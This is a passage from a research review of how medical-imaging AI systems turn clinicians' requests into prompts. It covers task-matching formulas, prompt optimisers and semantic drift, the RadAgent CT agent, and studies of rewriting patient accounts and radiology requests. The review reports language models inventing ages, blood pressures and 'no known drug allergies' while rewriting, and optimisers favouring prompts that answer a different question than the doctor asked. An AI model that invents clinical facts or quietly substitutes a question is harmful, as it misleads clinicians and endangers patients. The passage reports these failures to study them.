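Here, I is 1 if the network's intent matches the requested one and 0 otherwise. The value t measures how similar the network's target is to the requested target, and m measures the same for the imaging method. Both range from 0 to 1, and the system calculates them by comparing numerical representations of the words. The maximum score is 3.5. Sobhan and colleagues gave the target the largest weight because they wanted it to count more than the imaging method. They chose 1.5 after trying values between 1.2 and 2.0 on sample requests.

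With a threshold of 1.6, no single perfect match is enough, but any two are. A network with the right intent and imaging method scores

S = 1 + 1.5 × 0 + 1.0 × 1 = 2.0

even if its target has nothing to do with the request. A network with the right target and method but the wrong intent scores 2.5. A request to outline the areas of a chest X-ray affected by tuberculosis could therefore go to a network that only classifies the image, or to one that outlines the whole of both lungs.

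The check on the target is stricter for requests that contain less information. If the request doesn't name the imaging method and the system counts the missing field as zero, a network with the right intent needs a target similarity above 0.4 to pass, since 1 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.6. Adding the words "on this chest X-ray" removes that requirement for every chest X-ray network with the right intent.

These are calculations from the published formula, not observed failures. Sobhan and colleagues checked the threshold on annotated requests and report that it filtered out weak matches and kept all the correct ones. As another safeguard, the language model outputs an instruction to skip any task it classifies as outside the system's scope. This could well catch an entirely unrelated request, but it depends on the language model classifying the request correctly, and the researchers do not report how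 many of their test requests, if any, were out of scope. They also do not describe a minimum target similarity, which would be a simple way to close the gap.

A task that nearly matches the question is probably more dangerous than an unrelated one. Five of the system's 12 tasks concern chest X-rays: outlining the lungs, detecting tuberculosis, detecting COVID-19, detecting viral pneumonia, and distinguishing among several lung conditions. Suppose the surgical doctor asks directly whether there is pneumonia. Pneumonia after an operation is usually bacterial, but the closest network was trained on images of viral pneumonia. If the similarity between "pneumonia" and "viral pneumonia" were 0.8, the network would score 3.2 out of 3.5, and the language model would be unlikely to skip the task. Yet a "No" from this network would be weak evidence against a bacterial infection. The question is realistic,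 because Sobhan and colleagues list "Do you find pneumonia in the given image?" among the simple requests their system should handle.

### How often the fields were right

Sobhan and colleagues tested the system with 100 requests, half of them with a single task and half with several. The requests contained 165 tasks in total.

| What the researchers checked | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 164 of 165 | 99.4% |
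| Target | 163 of 165 | 98.8% |
| Choice of network | 161 of 165 | 97.6% |
| Conditions | 57 of 60 | 95.0% |
| Dependencies between tasks | 57 of 60 | 95.0% |
| Whole task | 160 of 165 | 97.0% |

The share of requests that succeeded completely may be slightly different. One of the five failures was a single-task request, and the other four came from between one and four requests with several tasks. Between 95 and 98 of the 100 requests therefore had no errors.

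These are good results for understanding requests, but the image networks also make errors. The tuberculosis network, for example, was right about roughly 90% of the X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen.

The test requests also differ from what doctors type on a ward. Many use elaborate synonyms, such as "pulmonary parenchyma" for the lungs, which Sobhan and colleagues acknowledge doctors rarely use. These synonyms make the test harder, but the requests are also complete sentences that spell out what to do, which makes it easier. The published examples also concern conditions and organs that the system covers. The 97% therefore probably describes performance on requests that fit the form.

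In one published failure, the request asks for a check for clouded areas in the lungs and continues, "If inconclusive, screen for viral lower respiratory tract infection." The system's conditions depend on whether an earlier task had a positive or a negative result, and "inconclusive" is neither. This may be why the language model failed, though Sobhan and colleagues don't explain the error in detail. Doctors often decide what to do next based on an unclear result, so a form with no option for one leaves out an ordinary part of their reasoning.

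### Requests outside the list

Every closed list leaves out something a clinician may ask about. If a request isn't on the list, a system like MedPrompt must either refuse it or force it into the nearest entry, because its image networks can't process text. The PSF-Med rule can also pass the original question to the VLM, which accepts any wording, even if it answers some wordings badly.

Refusals are inconvenient, but the doctor knows that the question has no answer yet. If the system instead forces the request into the nearest entry, the answer looks like any other. Ordinary testing may even favor systems that do this, because a test in which every request has a correct entry on the list never penalizes a system for failing to refuse.

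An "other" category gives the language model somewhere to put requests that don't fit, but the model still has to recognize those requests. Kang, Vorberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scan-do Attitude*, built a language-model agent that changes the settings of CT scans and does not interpret images. It first sorts each request into adding, modifying, deleting or "others", and passes only the first three kinds to the components that edit the settings. Misclassifying requests was still a typical cause of errors.

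A longer list covers more requests but contains more entries that resemble each other. MedPrompt's developers can add a task by training a network and registering its name. If they added one for bacterial pneumonia, the surgical doctor's question about "pneumonia" would have two close matches. If the target similarities were 0.80 and 0.79, the scores would be 3.20 and 3.185, and this medically meaningless difference would determine which disease the system looked for.

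Developers can also do without a fixed list. The language model in *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* can pick out any organ or disease term, because the detector that finds the matching region accepts free text. The off-the-shelf detector struggled with medical terms, so the researchers trained it further on medical images with marked organs and diseases. Accepting free text removes the formal limit on terms, but the detector may still fail on those that are rare in its training data. Without a list to read, such as the one with 14 findings, users can hardly tell in advance which terms the detector has learned well.

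### What developers gain from fields

A small set of possible prompts is easier to test thoroughly. With 14 findings, the PSF-Med template can produce only 14 sentences. A hospital could run each of them on its own images and count the missed findings and false alarms. If the formal wording made the VLM report pneumothorax too rarely, the developers could lower the cutoff for a positive answer to that sentence. They can't do this reliably for free text, because each new wording may change how often the VLM reports the finding.

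Separate fields also help developers locate errors. The MedPrompt results, for instance, suggest that conditions and dependencies need more work than targets, which a single score for the whole answer would not have shown.

Fields also leave a record that people can check. The agent that Kang and colleagues built lists the settings it plans to change for the user to review. In one logged case, a user asked for a side (lateral) view instead of a front view in the overview image that precedes a CT scan. The agent replaced "HeadToFeet" with "Lateral" in the field for the direction in which the table moves. A technologist who knows the scanner could spot this error at once, but someone who doesn't know what the field controls might find the entry plausible because the user asked for a lateral view.

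A correctly formatted form can still contain the wrong request. Kang and colleagues tested three language models. With the best one, GPT-4o, the scanner's software could read 83% of the edited files, but only 52% of the edits exactly matched the correct solution. The exact figures are uncertain because, judging from the published percentages, there were probably only about 23 test requests. Software that checks only the format would still have accepted many of the wrong edits.

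A reviewer also cannot notice a missing detail if the form has no field for it. For the surgical question, a form with the entries "classify", "pneumonia" and "chest X-ray" looks complete, although it omits the comparison with Tuesday. If the form also had a field for the earlier image, the reviewer would see that it was blank and know that something was missing.

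## Prompts written by optimisers and by agents

Developers decide the wording of a template or form in advance, whereas optimisers and agents generate prompts themselves. An optimiser tries many prompts before the system goes into use and keeps the one that scores best on examples with known answers. An agent is a language model that works on one case at a time, writing new prompts and sending them to image tools. Either can find prompts that developers would not have thought of, but a prompt that works better may also change the clinician's question.

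### How an optimiser searches

An optimiser looks for

p* = the prompt p that maximizes f(M(X, p), Y),

where X is a set of examples, M(X, p) stands for the model's answers with prompt p, Y for the correct answers, and f for a score such as accuracy. No program can try every possible prompt, so a language model usually proposes candidates after reading some of the current prompt's mistakes.

Zadenoori, Alhoshan and colleagues (2026), in *BT-APE*, describe one such search in detail. Their system handles only text. It sorts software requirements into classes, such as those that concern security and those that do not. The search works like this:

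1. The system sets aside 30% of the labeled examples to learn from, 30% to score prompts on, and 40% for a final test. It then scores a starting prompt.
2. A language model reads the current prompt and four examples, one correctly and one wrongly classified from each class, and proposes a revised prompt.
3. The system scores the revision and adds it to a ranked list. If it at least equals the best score so far, it becomes the current prompt.
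4. After three failures in a row, the search goes back to an earlier prompt that scored well.
5. After 20 rounds, the system runs the best prompt once on the final test examples.

The last step is important because the best of 20 candidates was probably helped by luck on the examples used to select it. On new examples, the selected prompts scored 0.11 to 0.14 higher on average than four ordinary ways of prompting. The score was a version of F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most cases of a class and raises few false alarms.

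### What optimisers gained on medical images

Singhvi, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Triage*, tested this approach on medical images with ten open VLMs and five tasks: answering radiology questions from Lau and colleagues' dataset, recognising findings in endoscopy images, recognising abnormalities on chest X-rays, classifying skin tone, and diagnosing skin conditions. For each of the 50 model-task pairs, they started from a hand-written prompt and ran four optimisers three times each, using a different set of 500 training examples each time. One optimiser only chose which worked examples to put in the prompt, one only rewrote the instructions, and two did both.

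At least one optimiser beat the hand-written prompt in 45 of the 50 combinations. With the best optimiser for each combination, the median relative gain was 53%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers appear to have picked the best of the four optimisers by their test scores. It also depends heavily on each model's starting score.

| Model | Task | Hand-written prompt | Best optimised prompt | Relative change |
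|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Skin tone | 1.9 | 65.7 | +3,358% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Skin tone | 7.7 | 61.5 | +699% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Radiology questions | 29.5 | 45.1 | +53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Radiology questions | 58.8 | 59.1 | +0.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | Radiology questions | 57.0 | 54.3 | −5% |
| MedGemma-4B | Endoscopy | 26.1 | 24.8 | −5% |
| MedGemma-4B | Chest X-rays | 37.5 | 32.7 | −13% |

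The skin tone task has three possible answers, "12", "34" and "56", each standing for two adjacent types on a six-point scale, so guessing would get about a third right. MedGemma-4B started at 1.9%, or 2 correct answers out of 104, which is far below chance, although Singhvi and colleagues call it near-random. The model was probably either not answering in the required form or misinterpreting the codes. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, started at 0%, stayed there with two of the optimisers and reached 83.2% with a third. Such gains are useful to anyone who has to get a system working, but they are weak evidence that the model has become better at judging skin tone. A person who noticed the problem could perhaps have fixed it by adding one sentence about the codes.

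Of the five tasks, the radiology questions are the closest to what a clinician might type, and the gains there were smaller. The median relative gain, calculated from the published scores, was about 11%. The four models that started near 30% gained between 9 and 16 points. Among the six that started above 40%, one gained 7.6 points and the other five changed by less than 3 points in either direction.

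MedGemma-4B, the only one of the ten models with medical training, did worse with every optimiser on three of the five tasks. Two of these losses could be chance, since the uncertainty on the optimised scores was 7.5 points for the radiology questions and 11.7 for endoscopy. The loss on chest X-rays is harder to attribute to chance, because it was 4.8 points with an uncertainty of 3.0. MedGemma-4B with the hand-written prompt had the best chest X-ray result in the study. Singhvi and colleagues write that the hand-written prompt won in only one of the 50 combinations, Llama 3.2 11B on chest X-rays. But their table shows that model improving slightly, from 21.0 to 21.9, and five other combinations getting worse, which agrees with the count of 45.

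Some of the small gains may not be improvements either. On the chest X-rays, three models ended with a score of exactly 20.4 under several optimisers, with no variation between runs. This counts as a gain for Llama 3.2 90B, which started at 18.8. The researchers suggest that repeated runs on a small test set often arrive at similar prompts, but a simpler explanation is that all three models gave the same fixed answer to every X-ray. Similar prompts would explain why one model repeated its score, but hardly why three models shared it.

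Optimisers for text-only models also give uneven results. In *RIOT*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested an optimiser called TextGrad on GPT-3.5. It raised accuracy at counting objects from 71.0% to 88.3%, but lowered accuracy on questions about dates from 76.1% to 71.9%. A hospital that wants to use an optimised prompt therefore has to test it against the plain prompt on its own model and task.

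### Why a better score does not protect the meaning

The optimisers in *Prompt Triage* rewrote the instruction that accompanies every case in a task but left the individual questions unchanged. The new instructions could still interfere with those questions. For the radiology questions, the hand-written instruction was to answer the question about the image in a word or a sentence. One optimised version also tells the VLM to check a brain MRI for changes where the gray and white matter meet, and to look for abnormalities on a CT scan. These directions seem to come from particular training examples, but the VLM receives them with every question, including those about chest X-rays.

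Singhvi and colleagues print this prompt as a sample from Qwen2.5-VL-72B with the optimiser MIPROv2, the pairing with the highest average score on the radiology questions. Another sample, for chest X-rays, includes the comment that "the image showed increased opacity" and a warning against concluding too quickly that this is consolidation. The comment was about one training image, but it appears twice in the finished prompt, which is used for every patient.

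Nothing in the search pushes it to remove such sentences as long as the score holds up, because the formula for p* rewards correct answers and contains no term for what the prompt means. The search may even favor changes of meaning. Zadenoori and colleagues measured how far each new prompt moved from the previous one, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Across 287 prompts from 15 searches, larger moves went with higher F1 scores (a standardized coefficient of 0.164), after allowing for differences between searches. They interpret this to mean that light paraphrasing rarely helps and that the optimiser makes progress through substantial revisions. They caution that the finding describes successful searches and is not advice on how to write a prompt. The measure compares only consecutive prompts, so a search could end far from its starting point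 through a series of small steps.

In image generation, where a person types a description and a model draws it, researchers have treated this as a fault to correct. Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Sem-DPO*, define semantic drift as the distance between a person's original prompt x and the optimised prompt y:

d(x, y) = 1 − cos(e(x), e(y)),

where e(x) and e(y) are the embeddings of the two prompts and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Drift counts as significant when d reaches a threshold that the user chooses. (Zhou and colleagues use the same term for something else, an optimised prompt that loses useful content and fails on cases it used to get right.)

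Mohamed and colleagues started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method. DPO trains a language model on pairs of rewritten prompts to favor the one whose picture scored higher with a model of human taste. The training includes no check that the picture still shows what the person asked for. On all three of their datasets, pictures from the DPO prompts matched the request less well than pictures from people's own prompts. The differences were modest; for example, the DPO pictures scored 0.2476 on a standard measure of similarity between text and image, compared with 0.2600 for people's own prompts. On two of the datasets, the DPO pictures also scored lower for human preference.

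Their remedy weights each training pair by exp(−8d), where d is the drift of the preferred prompt. A pair with a drift of 0.1 keeps 45% of its influence, and a pair with a drift of 0.3 keeps 9%. With this weighting, the rewriter beat both ordinary DPO and people's own prompts on similarity and preference in all three datasets. As Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge, how well the method protects meaning depends on the embeddings. Swapping "left" for "right" changes only one word, so the measured drift may be small even though the meaning has changed.

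Whether drift does harm depends on what the optimiser is allowed to change. In *BT-APE*, it could edit only the class definitions. The output format and the labels that people had given to the requirements stayed fixed. Those labels define the task, so a new definition of "security requirement" is better if it leads the model to agree with them more often, even if it is completely different from the old one.

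A clinician's question comes with no independent standard for checking a rewrite, because the question itself determines which answer is correct. Developers could create one by collecting questions with correct answers to the original wording, then scoring the rewriter against those answers. This is much better than scoring it against the rewritten prompt, but it still misses some changes to the question's meaning.

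Suppose they collect 100 questions like the one from the surgical ward, "Is the left base any worse than on Tuesday?" For 90 of the patients, the correct answer happens to be the same as for "Is pneumonia present?" The VLM answers the pneumonia question correctly for 95% of patients but the original question for only 70%. If these rates hold equally for all patients, the two options compare as follows:

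| | Original question | Rewritten as the pneumonia question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the 90 patients with matching answers | 63 | 85.5 |
| Correct for the 10 patients with different answers | 7 | 0.5 |
| Total correct out of 100 | 70 | 86 |

The optimiser would choose the pneumonia question. One could defend that choice, since 86 correct answers are better than 70. But the doctor believes that the answer is about the change since Tuesday and cannot tell which patients are among the ten. For those ten, the system is now wrong almost every time because it accurately answers the pneumonia question instead of the doctor's. If the test set contained only two such patients, the rewrite would score even higher.

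### An agent that questions the image

An optimiser finishes its work before the clinician asks a question, whereas an agent can write each new prompt in response to the last answer.

Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026), in *RadAgent*, built an agent that writes reports on chest CT scans. At its center is Qwen3-14B, a language model that works only with text and learns about the scan through ten tools. These include:

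- CT-Chat, a VLM for whole CT scans, which the agent can use both to draft a report and to answer single questions
- a second VLM, Gemma 3 27B, which answers questions about individual slices of the scan
- a classifier that gives probabilities for 18 chest conditions
- tools that outline organs or fluid, pick out slices, and adjust the contrast.

The agent starts with a draft report from CT-Chat and works through a nine-item checklist, from the airways and lung tissue to the bones and any medical devices. Another language model drafted the checklist, and a radiologist corrected it. For each item, the agent chooses a question and a tool to send it to, and updates a running list of findings. When it judges that it has enough information, it turns the latest list into the final report.

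The developers kept the checklist short so that the agent could learn the details by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. For the last part of the training, the reward was:

R = report quality + 0.2 × variety of tools + 0.2 × use of tool results + 0.1 × calls without errors + 0.2 × judge's score.

Report quality measures agreement with the radiologist's report. The judge is another language model, which rates whether the agent followed the checklist and used its tools in a sensible order. When the developers left the judge out, the agent stopped following the checklist. This training is also a search guided by a score, and the score doesn't measure whether the agent's questions match what the user asked. That does little harm while every request is for a full report, because the radiologist's report then serves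 the same purpose as the labels in *BT-APE*. Training the agent this way on specific questions from clinicians would bring back the problem of the ten patients.

### One request, many questions

A published log of one case begins with a user who asks for the radiology report on a chest CT. The agent turned that sentence into a series of requests:

| What the agent requested | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
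| A draft report | CT-Chat | A draft |
| Probabilities for 18 conditions | Classifier | A list |
| Several checks of the airways, lungs, pleura, heart and abdomen | CT-Chat | Hazy areas in the lungs that suggest viral pneumonia |
| Whether there are any catheters, tubes, pacemakers or clips, where they are, and any complications | CT-Chat | A request to provide the scan |
| Five slices of the scan | Slice extractor | Five images |
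| Whether there are any catheters, tubes, pacemakers or clips | Gemma 3 27B | Catheters, a surgical clip and a possible pacemaker |

The clinician wrote none of these questions, and the wording of each can affect its answer. The agent's second question about devices is narrower than its first, because it no longer asks about position or complications. Gemma 3 27B described some positions anyway. Nobody had asked it about complications, and the final report does not mention any, which a reader could easily take to mean that there were none.

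The agent reworded the prompt after CT-Chat asked for a scan it should already have had. Under its standing instructions, the agent should respond to such a failure by rephrasing the prompt, trying another tool or moving on, and should not ask the doctor for more information. This is a sensible way to recover from a technical fault, and the second attempt did find the devices. The log records both versions, so a reader can compare them, but the finished report does not show which questions were used to produce it.

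In another log, the final report contains the sentence "devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present." The agent almost certainly asked whether any such devices were present and turned its question into a statement after a tool returned yes. The sentence doesn't specify which of the five was present, which a radiologist would want to know.

Asking many questions also creates more chances for a false alarm. If an agent asked one question for each of the nine checklist items and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a healthy patient would be

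1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%,

provided that the errors were independent. RadAgent's instructions tell it to double-check findings with other tools and go with the majority. This should remove some false alarms, but not those where several tools make the same mistake.

### What the agent gained

On the main test set, RadAgent's reports scored 5.8 points higher than CT-Chat's own reports in macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for 18 conditions, so rare conditions count as much as common ones. Micro-F1, which pools all the conditions, was 5.1 points higher. The agent also did better on scans from another hospital system, and false hints in the request misled it less often than they misled CT-Chat.

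Roschewitz and colleagues give a relative macro-F1 gain of 35.4%, which implies a rise from about 16 to about 22. The reports improved a good deal, but they still omitted many findings or included many that were not there.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from better questions. After training, the agent usually got a draft report from CT-Chat, consulted the classifier, and then questioned CT-Chat repeatedly. Narrow questions may have drawn out findings that CT-Chat had left out of its draft. But the classifier covers 18 chest conditions, apparently the same 18 that the test counts, so consulting it could have raised the score even if the questions added nothing. A version of the agent without reinforcement learning, with the same tools and checklist, already beat CT-Chat in macro-F1. On scans from the other hospital system, however, this version did worse than CT-Chat in micro-F1,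 and only the trained agent did better. Training therefore helped, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing tools and how much from wording questions.

*RadAgents* (2026), which covers a different system with a similar name, offers a cleaner comparison. It describes a team of agents for chest X-rays that follow written workflows modeled on radiologists' habits. In one experiment, the researchers tested a single agent with and without these workflows, keeping its tools the same. The workflows raised its accuracy from 61.3% to 63.5% on one set of questions and from 68.0% to 71.0% on another, so prescribing a series of smaller steps seems to help by two or three points.

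### Agents and specific questions

RadAgent's results concern full reports, where the clinician asks no specific question that could be lost. *RadAgents* also takes specific questions, and tends to expand them. Given "Is there lung opacity?", its coordinating agent sets four goals: determine whether there is an opacity, identify its type, locate it, and verify the answer. The first goal keeps the clinician's question. The others may save the clinician a follow-up question, but they also add answers that can be wrong.

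The researchers checked how often the coordinator passed a task to the right specialist agents. In 100 test cases, it did so 87% of the time with a small language model and 93% with a larger one. This test would not detect a question that reached the right specialist but lost part of its meaning on the way.

The agent in *CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) has less freedom. Its language model never receives the X-ray. The model matches each question to one or more of 12 diagnostic tasks, such as measuring the width of the heart, and fixed programs take the measurements. The agent identified the right task for 99.8% of questions with Gemini 3 Flash as the language model, but for only 86.3% with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The questions were easy to match because Gemini 3 Flash had written them to be answerable with the 12 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether the matches were correct.

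The surgical doctor's question would be a harder test for any of these agents. RadAgent's checklist includes consolidation, collapsed lung and fluid, so an agent with a similar checklist for X-rays could well notice lost volume at the left base. But none of the nine items requires comparing the scan with an earlier one, so the agent could complete its checklist and describe today's image thoroughly without checking how the left base looked on Tuesday.

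## What rewriting gained and lost when it was measured

RadAgent had tools that CT-Chat lacked, so its results don't show the effect of wording alone. A cleaner test gives one model the same case twice, once in its original words and once after rewriting. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind, though it used text-only models and rewrote patients' accounts of their illnesses instead of clinicians' questions. Its results still bear on prompt rewriters because it measured both whether clinical wording helps a model and how much information the rewriting loses or makes up.

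### The same case in three voices

Singh and colleagues had a language model retell 1,000 cases from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, each in three voices. The clinical version reads like a doctor's write-up. The patient narrates the other two versions, which the researchers call "marked". In the socioeconomic version the patient talks about money and work, and in the cultural version the patient talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. A separate automated check confirmed that each retelling contained every fact in the exam case, and three physicians who read 300 of the retellings found no fact missing or altered.

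Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, then answered the questions. On average, they were right 63.5% of the time with the clinical version, 54.6% with the socioeconomic one and 53.1% with the cultural one. All 12 models did worse with both the socioeconomic and cultural versions than with the clinical one, by an average of 9.6 points. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy dropped at least as much.

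In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become rude and forgetful and struggles to find words. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a dementia that affects behavior and language. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose correctly. In the cultural version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models interpreted the metaphor as a symptom, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because 8 of 11 also chose Lewy body dementia in the socioeconomic version, where he says plainly that he isn't seeing things.

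The retellings are not strict paraphrases. The marked versions average 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 for the clinical one, and most add a detail that could matter medically, such as a home remedy. The language model also wrote them with a higher randomness setting. Length and added details did not explain the drop in accuracy, and missing ages explained only a small part of it. In 84 socioeconomic retellings, the language model appended the complete exam case to the patient's story, but accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical version. Singh and colleagues therefore claim only that models are sensitive to these particular retellings, and leave open whether the voice itself is the cause.

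### Rewriting the account before answering

Their remedy uses the same model twice:

1. The model rewrites the patient's account as a short case description in the third person. Its instructions are to keep the age, the sex, every symptom the patient reports or denies, every number, and all medicines, remedies and test results. It should drop money worries, family pressure, emotion and metaphor, add nothing, and suggest no diagnosis.
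2. The model answers from the rewritten case, the exam's question sentence and the four options. It no longer has the patient's account.

The main results cover 11 of the 12 models because one could not follow this procedure. With rewriting, the penalty for a marked voice fell from 9.8 points to 4.7, and accuracy on the marked versions rose by 3.9 points.

| Method | Clinical voice | Marked voices | Penalty (points) |
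|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Ignore the patient's way of speaking | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Reason step by step and ignore the way of speaking | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewrite as prose, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

Telling a model to ignore how the patient speaks did very little, even though the same model did better after restating the account in clinical language. Asking the models to reason step by step was more accurate overall than rewriting, because it helped just as much with the marked voices and also helped with the clinical one. The advantage of rewriting is that the answer depends less on who is telling the story. However, about a quarter of the reduction in the accuracy gap between the clinical and marked voices came from slightly worse answers to the clinical versions. Singh and colleagues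 suggest combining rewriting with step-by-step reasoning, but they have not tested this.

The average gain also combines changes in both directions. Before rewriting, 54.7% of the answers to marked versions were correct. Rewriting made 19.8% of those correct answers wrong, which is about 11 in every 100 answers overall. Since accuracy still rose to 58.6%, about 15 in every 100 must have gone from wrong to right. In total, about 26 in every 100 answers changed between right and wrong, for a net gain of about four correct answers.

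Some of the gain came from a clearer question, which the researchers copied from the exam rather than leaving the rewriter to write it. When the models answered directly, they usually had to work from the patient's version, such as "What's going on with me?" After the rewrite, they received the exam's own sentence, "What is the most likely diagnosis?" The penalty shrank by 3.3 points in the 207 cases where both marked versions already contained the exam's sentence, and by 5.6 points in the remaining cases.

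### Prose or fixed fields

Singh and colleagues also ran the procedure with a form in place of prose. The model filled in fields for age, sex, main complaint, onset, symptoms present and absent, vital signs, examination, laboratory results, imaging, medications, history, allergies and one sentence of other context. It then answered from the completed form.

The form reduced the penalty for a marked voice to 4.9 points, about as much as prose did. However, it was 7.1 points less accurate than prose overall, with lower accuracy in all 11 models. It was also less accurate than no rewriting. The penalty shrank because accuracy fell more on the clinical versions (8.1 points) than on the marked ones (3.2 points).

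| What the model answered from | Facts kept, clinical | Facts kept, socioeconomic | Facts kept, cultural | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original account | all | all | all | 57.9% |
| Prose rewrite | 96% | 84% | 81% | 60.2% |
| Completed form | 80% | 73% | 72% | 53.1% |

Software could read 95.9% of the forms, and prose was still 6.8 points more accurate on the questions where all three forms were readable, so faulty formatting did not cause the gap. Most of what the forms lost was context, such as what the patient had been exposed to, which symptoms were absent and which kind of scan had produced a result. The forms had no field for exposures or for remedies the patient had taken. Their instructions also told the model to leave out home remedies, while the prose instructions told it to keep them.

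For this reason, Singh and colleagues caution that the result applies to their form and instructions, not to structure in general. Their figures support this. The form kept 80% of the facts in the clinical versions, and the models answered 56.4% of the questions correctly. Prose kept 81–84% of the facts in the marked versions, and the models answered 58.6% correctly. The comparison is rough because the source texts differ, but it suggests that the missing facts lowered accuracy more than the format did. A form with better fields might do as well as prose, although any fixed list of fields will leave something out.

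In another variant, the model received both the patient's account and the completed form. Accuracy on the marked versions was 56.1%, compared with 51.5% for the form alone, and the penalty was 6.5 points. Keeping the original account recovered much of the lost accuracy but also brought back some of the sensitivity to voice. The researchers did not test the account together with the prose rewrite, an obvious design for a cautious system.

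More elaborate systems had lower overall accuracy. Adding a reasoning agent to the form gave 52.7%, and also adding medical calculators and a drug database gave 50.8%.

### Invented ages, blood pressures and allergies

The rewriting instructions forbade the models to add or infer anything, but they did. In 34% of the rewrites of marked accounts, the model stated an age in figures that the account did not give, with a median error of 8 years. About half of the marked accounts gave no age in figures, so the models seem to have supplied one for most of these. Readers easily trust an age, and it can change which diagnosis is most likely.

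The models also made up measurements. A vital sign, laboratory value or dose that was not in the account appeared in 29% of rewrites of the socioeconomic versions, 19% for the cultural versions and 8% for the clinical versions. Stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were also common, so a patient who had not mentioned allergies was described as having none.

Twelve percent of the invented values matched the original exam case, so the models had probably seen some of these cases in training. A new patient's blood pressure would not be in the training data, so a model could not reproduce it from there.

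The share of marked rewrites in which the model made something up ranged from 5% for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B. Ministral was also the only one of the 11 models whose overall accuracy clearly fell with rewriting, by 3.3 points. But Gemma gained only 0.8 points, compared with 5.3 for Qwen3-8B, so avoiding inventions is not enough to make rewriting useful.

For a sample of 100 questions, another language model compared each rewrite with its source and listed the additions that could matter clinically. It listed an average of 3.1 additions per rewrite for socioeconomic versions, 2.5 for cultural versions and 0.7 for clinical ones. Each addition was associated with a 1.0-point lower chance of a correct answer, after adjusting for the question, the model and the share of facts kept.

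If the figures are taken at face value, the additions reduced the gain from rewriting by about 3 points on socioeconomic versions and 2.5 on cultural ones. The net gains were 4.2 and 3.6 points, so a rewriter that invented nothing might gain nearly twice as much. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the additions caused the errors, and because nobody checked the language model's lists against a clinician's judgement.

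After rewriting, the marked versions in the same sample still did 2.0 points worse than the clinical ones, mostly because the rewrites left out facts. The difference disappeared once Singh and colleagues adjusted for how many facts each rewrite had kept. Long personal stories seem to be harder to restate completely.

Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, which its developers had trained further on medical text, was the model that could not follow the procedure. After rewriting, only 23% of its answers were in a usable form, and its overall accuracy fell by 37.9 points to about 10%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Singh and colleagues suggest that the medical training had damaged its ability to follow instructions. MedGemma-4B, the other medical model, gained 3.1 points on the marked versions.

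Rewriting raises average overall accuracy by 2.2 points when OpenBioLLM is excluded, but lowers it by 1.2 points when OpenBioLLM is included. Excluding it is reasonable if the question is whether rewriting helps models that can do it. A hospital with a similar model could avoid the problem by using a different model as the rewriter. Every model in this study rewrote for itself, so the results do not show how well a weaker model would perform with a stronger rewriter.

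### Request forms rewritten for radiologists

Rewriting appears much safer in *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues, 2026), a study of radiology request forms. A radiologist in Bonn wrote 100 forms modeled on real ones, half for CT and half for MRI, keeping the clipped style, odd abbreviations, typing errors and ambiguities of the originals. Five language models (GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and open models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) had to choose a suitable scan for each form and rewrite its indication, which is the patient's history and the clinical question. Each model did the task once in free text and once in a fixed format.

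A radiologist rated each rewritten indication as "improved" if it was clearer and more clinically precise than the original and contained no factual inaccuracies, and as "not improved" otherwise. The radiologist rated 976 of 1,000 as improved, with rates between 92% and 100% depending on the model and format.

Bahaaeldin and colleagues report that the models rewrote the indications without hallucinations. But they do not explain why the other 24 failed. Because a single yes/no rating covers both clarity and accuracy, some of the 24 may have contained errors, or they may only have been no clearer than the originals. Even with a perfect score on 100 forms, the true success rate could be as low as 96.3%, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval.

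A model could also write a clear indication but choose the wrong scan. With the fixed format, GPT-5-Thinking improved all 100 indications but got the scan type, body region, contrast and urgency all correct on only 53 forms, compared with 76 in free text. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the fixed format, rising from 53 in free text to 66, and the three open models barely changed. The scoring may explain part of these differences, because radiologists graded the free-text answers entirely by hand, while software first compared the fixed-format answers with the reference. Still, the opposite results for GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini are another reason not to generalise from one comparison of free text with a fixed format.

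A rewriter can also add useful facts if it has access to the patient's record. Hallinan, Leow and colleagues (2026), in *Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 the original text of 608 real MRI requests, along with notes and earlier imaging reports that the researchers had selected by hand. One radiologist rated 20.4% of the clinicians' requests as having limited or deficient information, compared with 0.7% of the expanded versions. A second radiologist's figures were 4.1% and 0%. The improved requests included seven for spine scans in which the clinician had not mentioned the patient's earlier spinal surgery.

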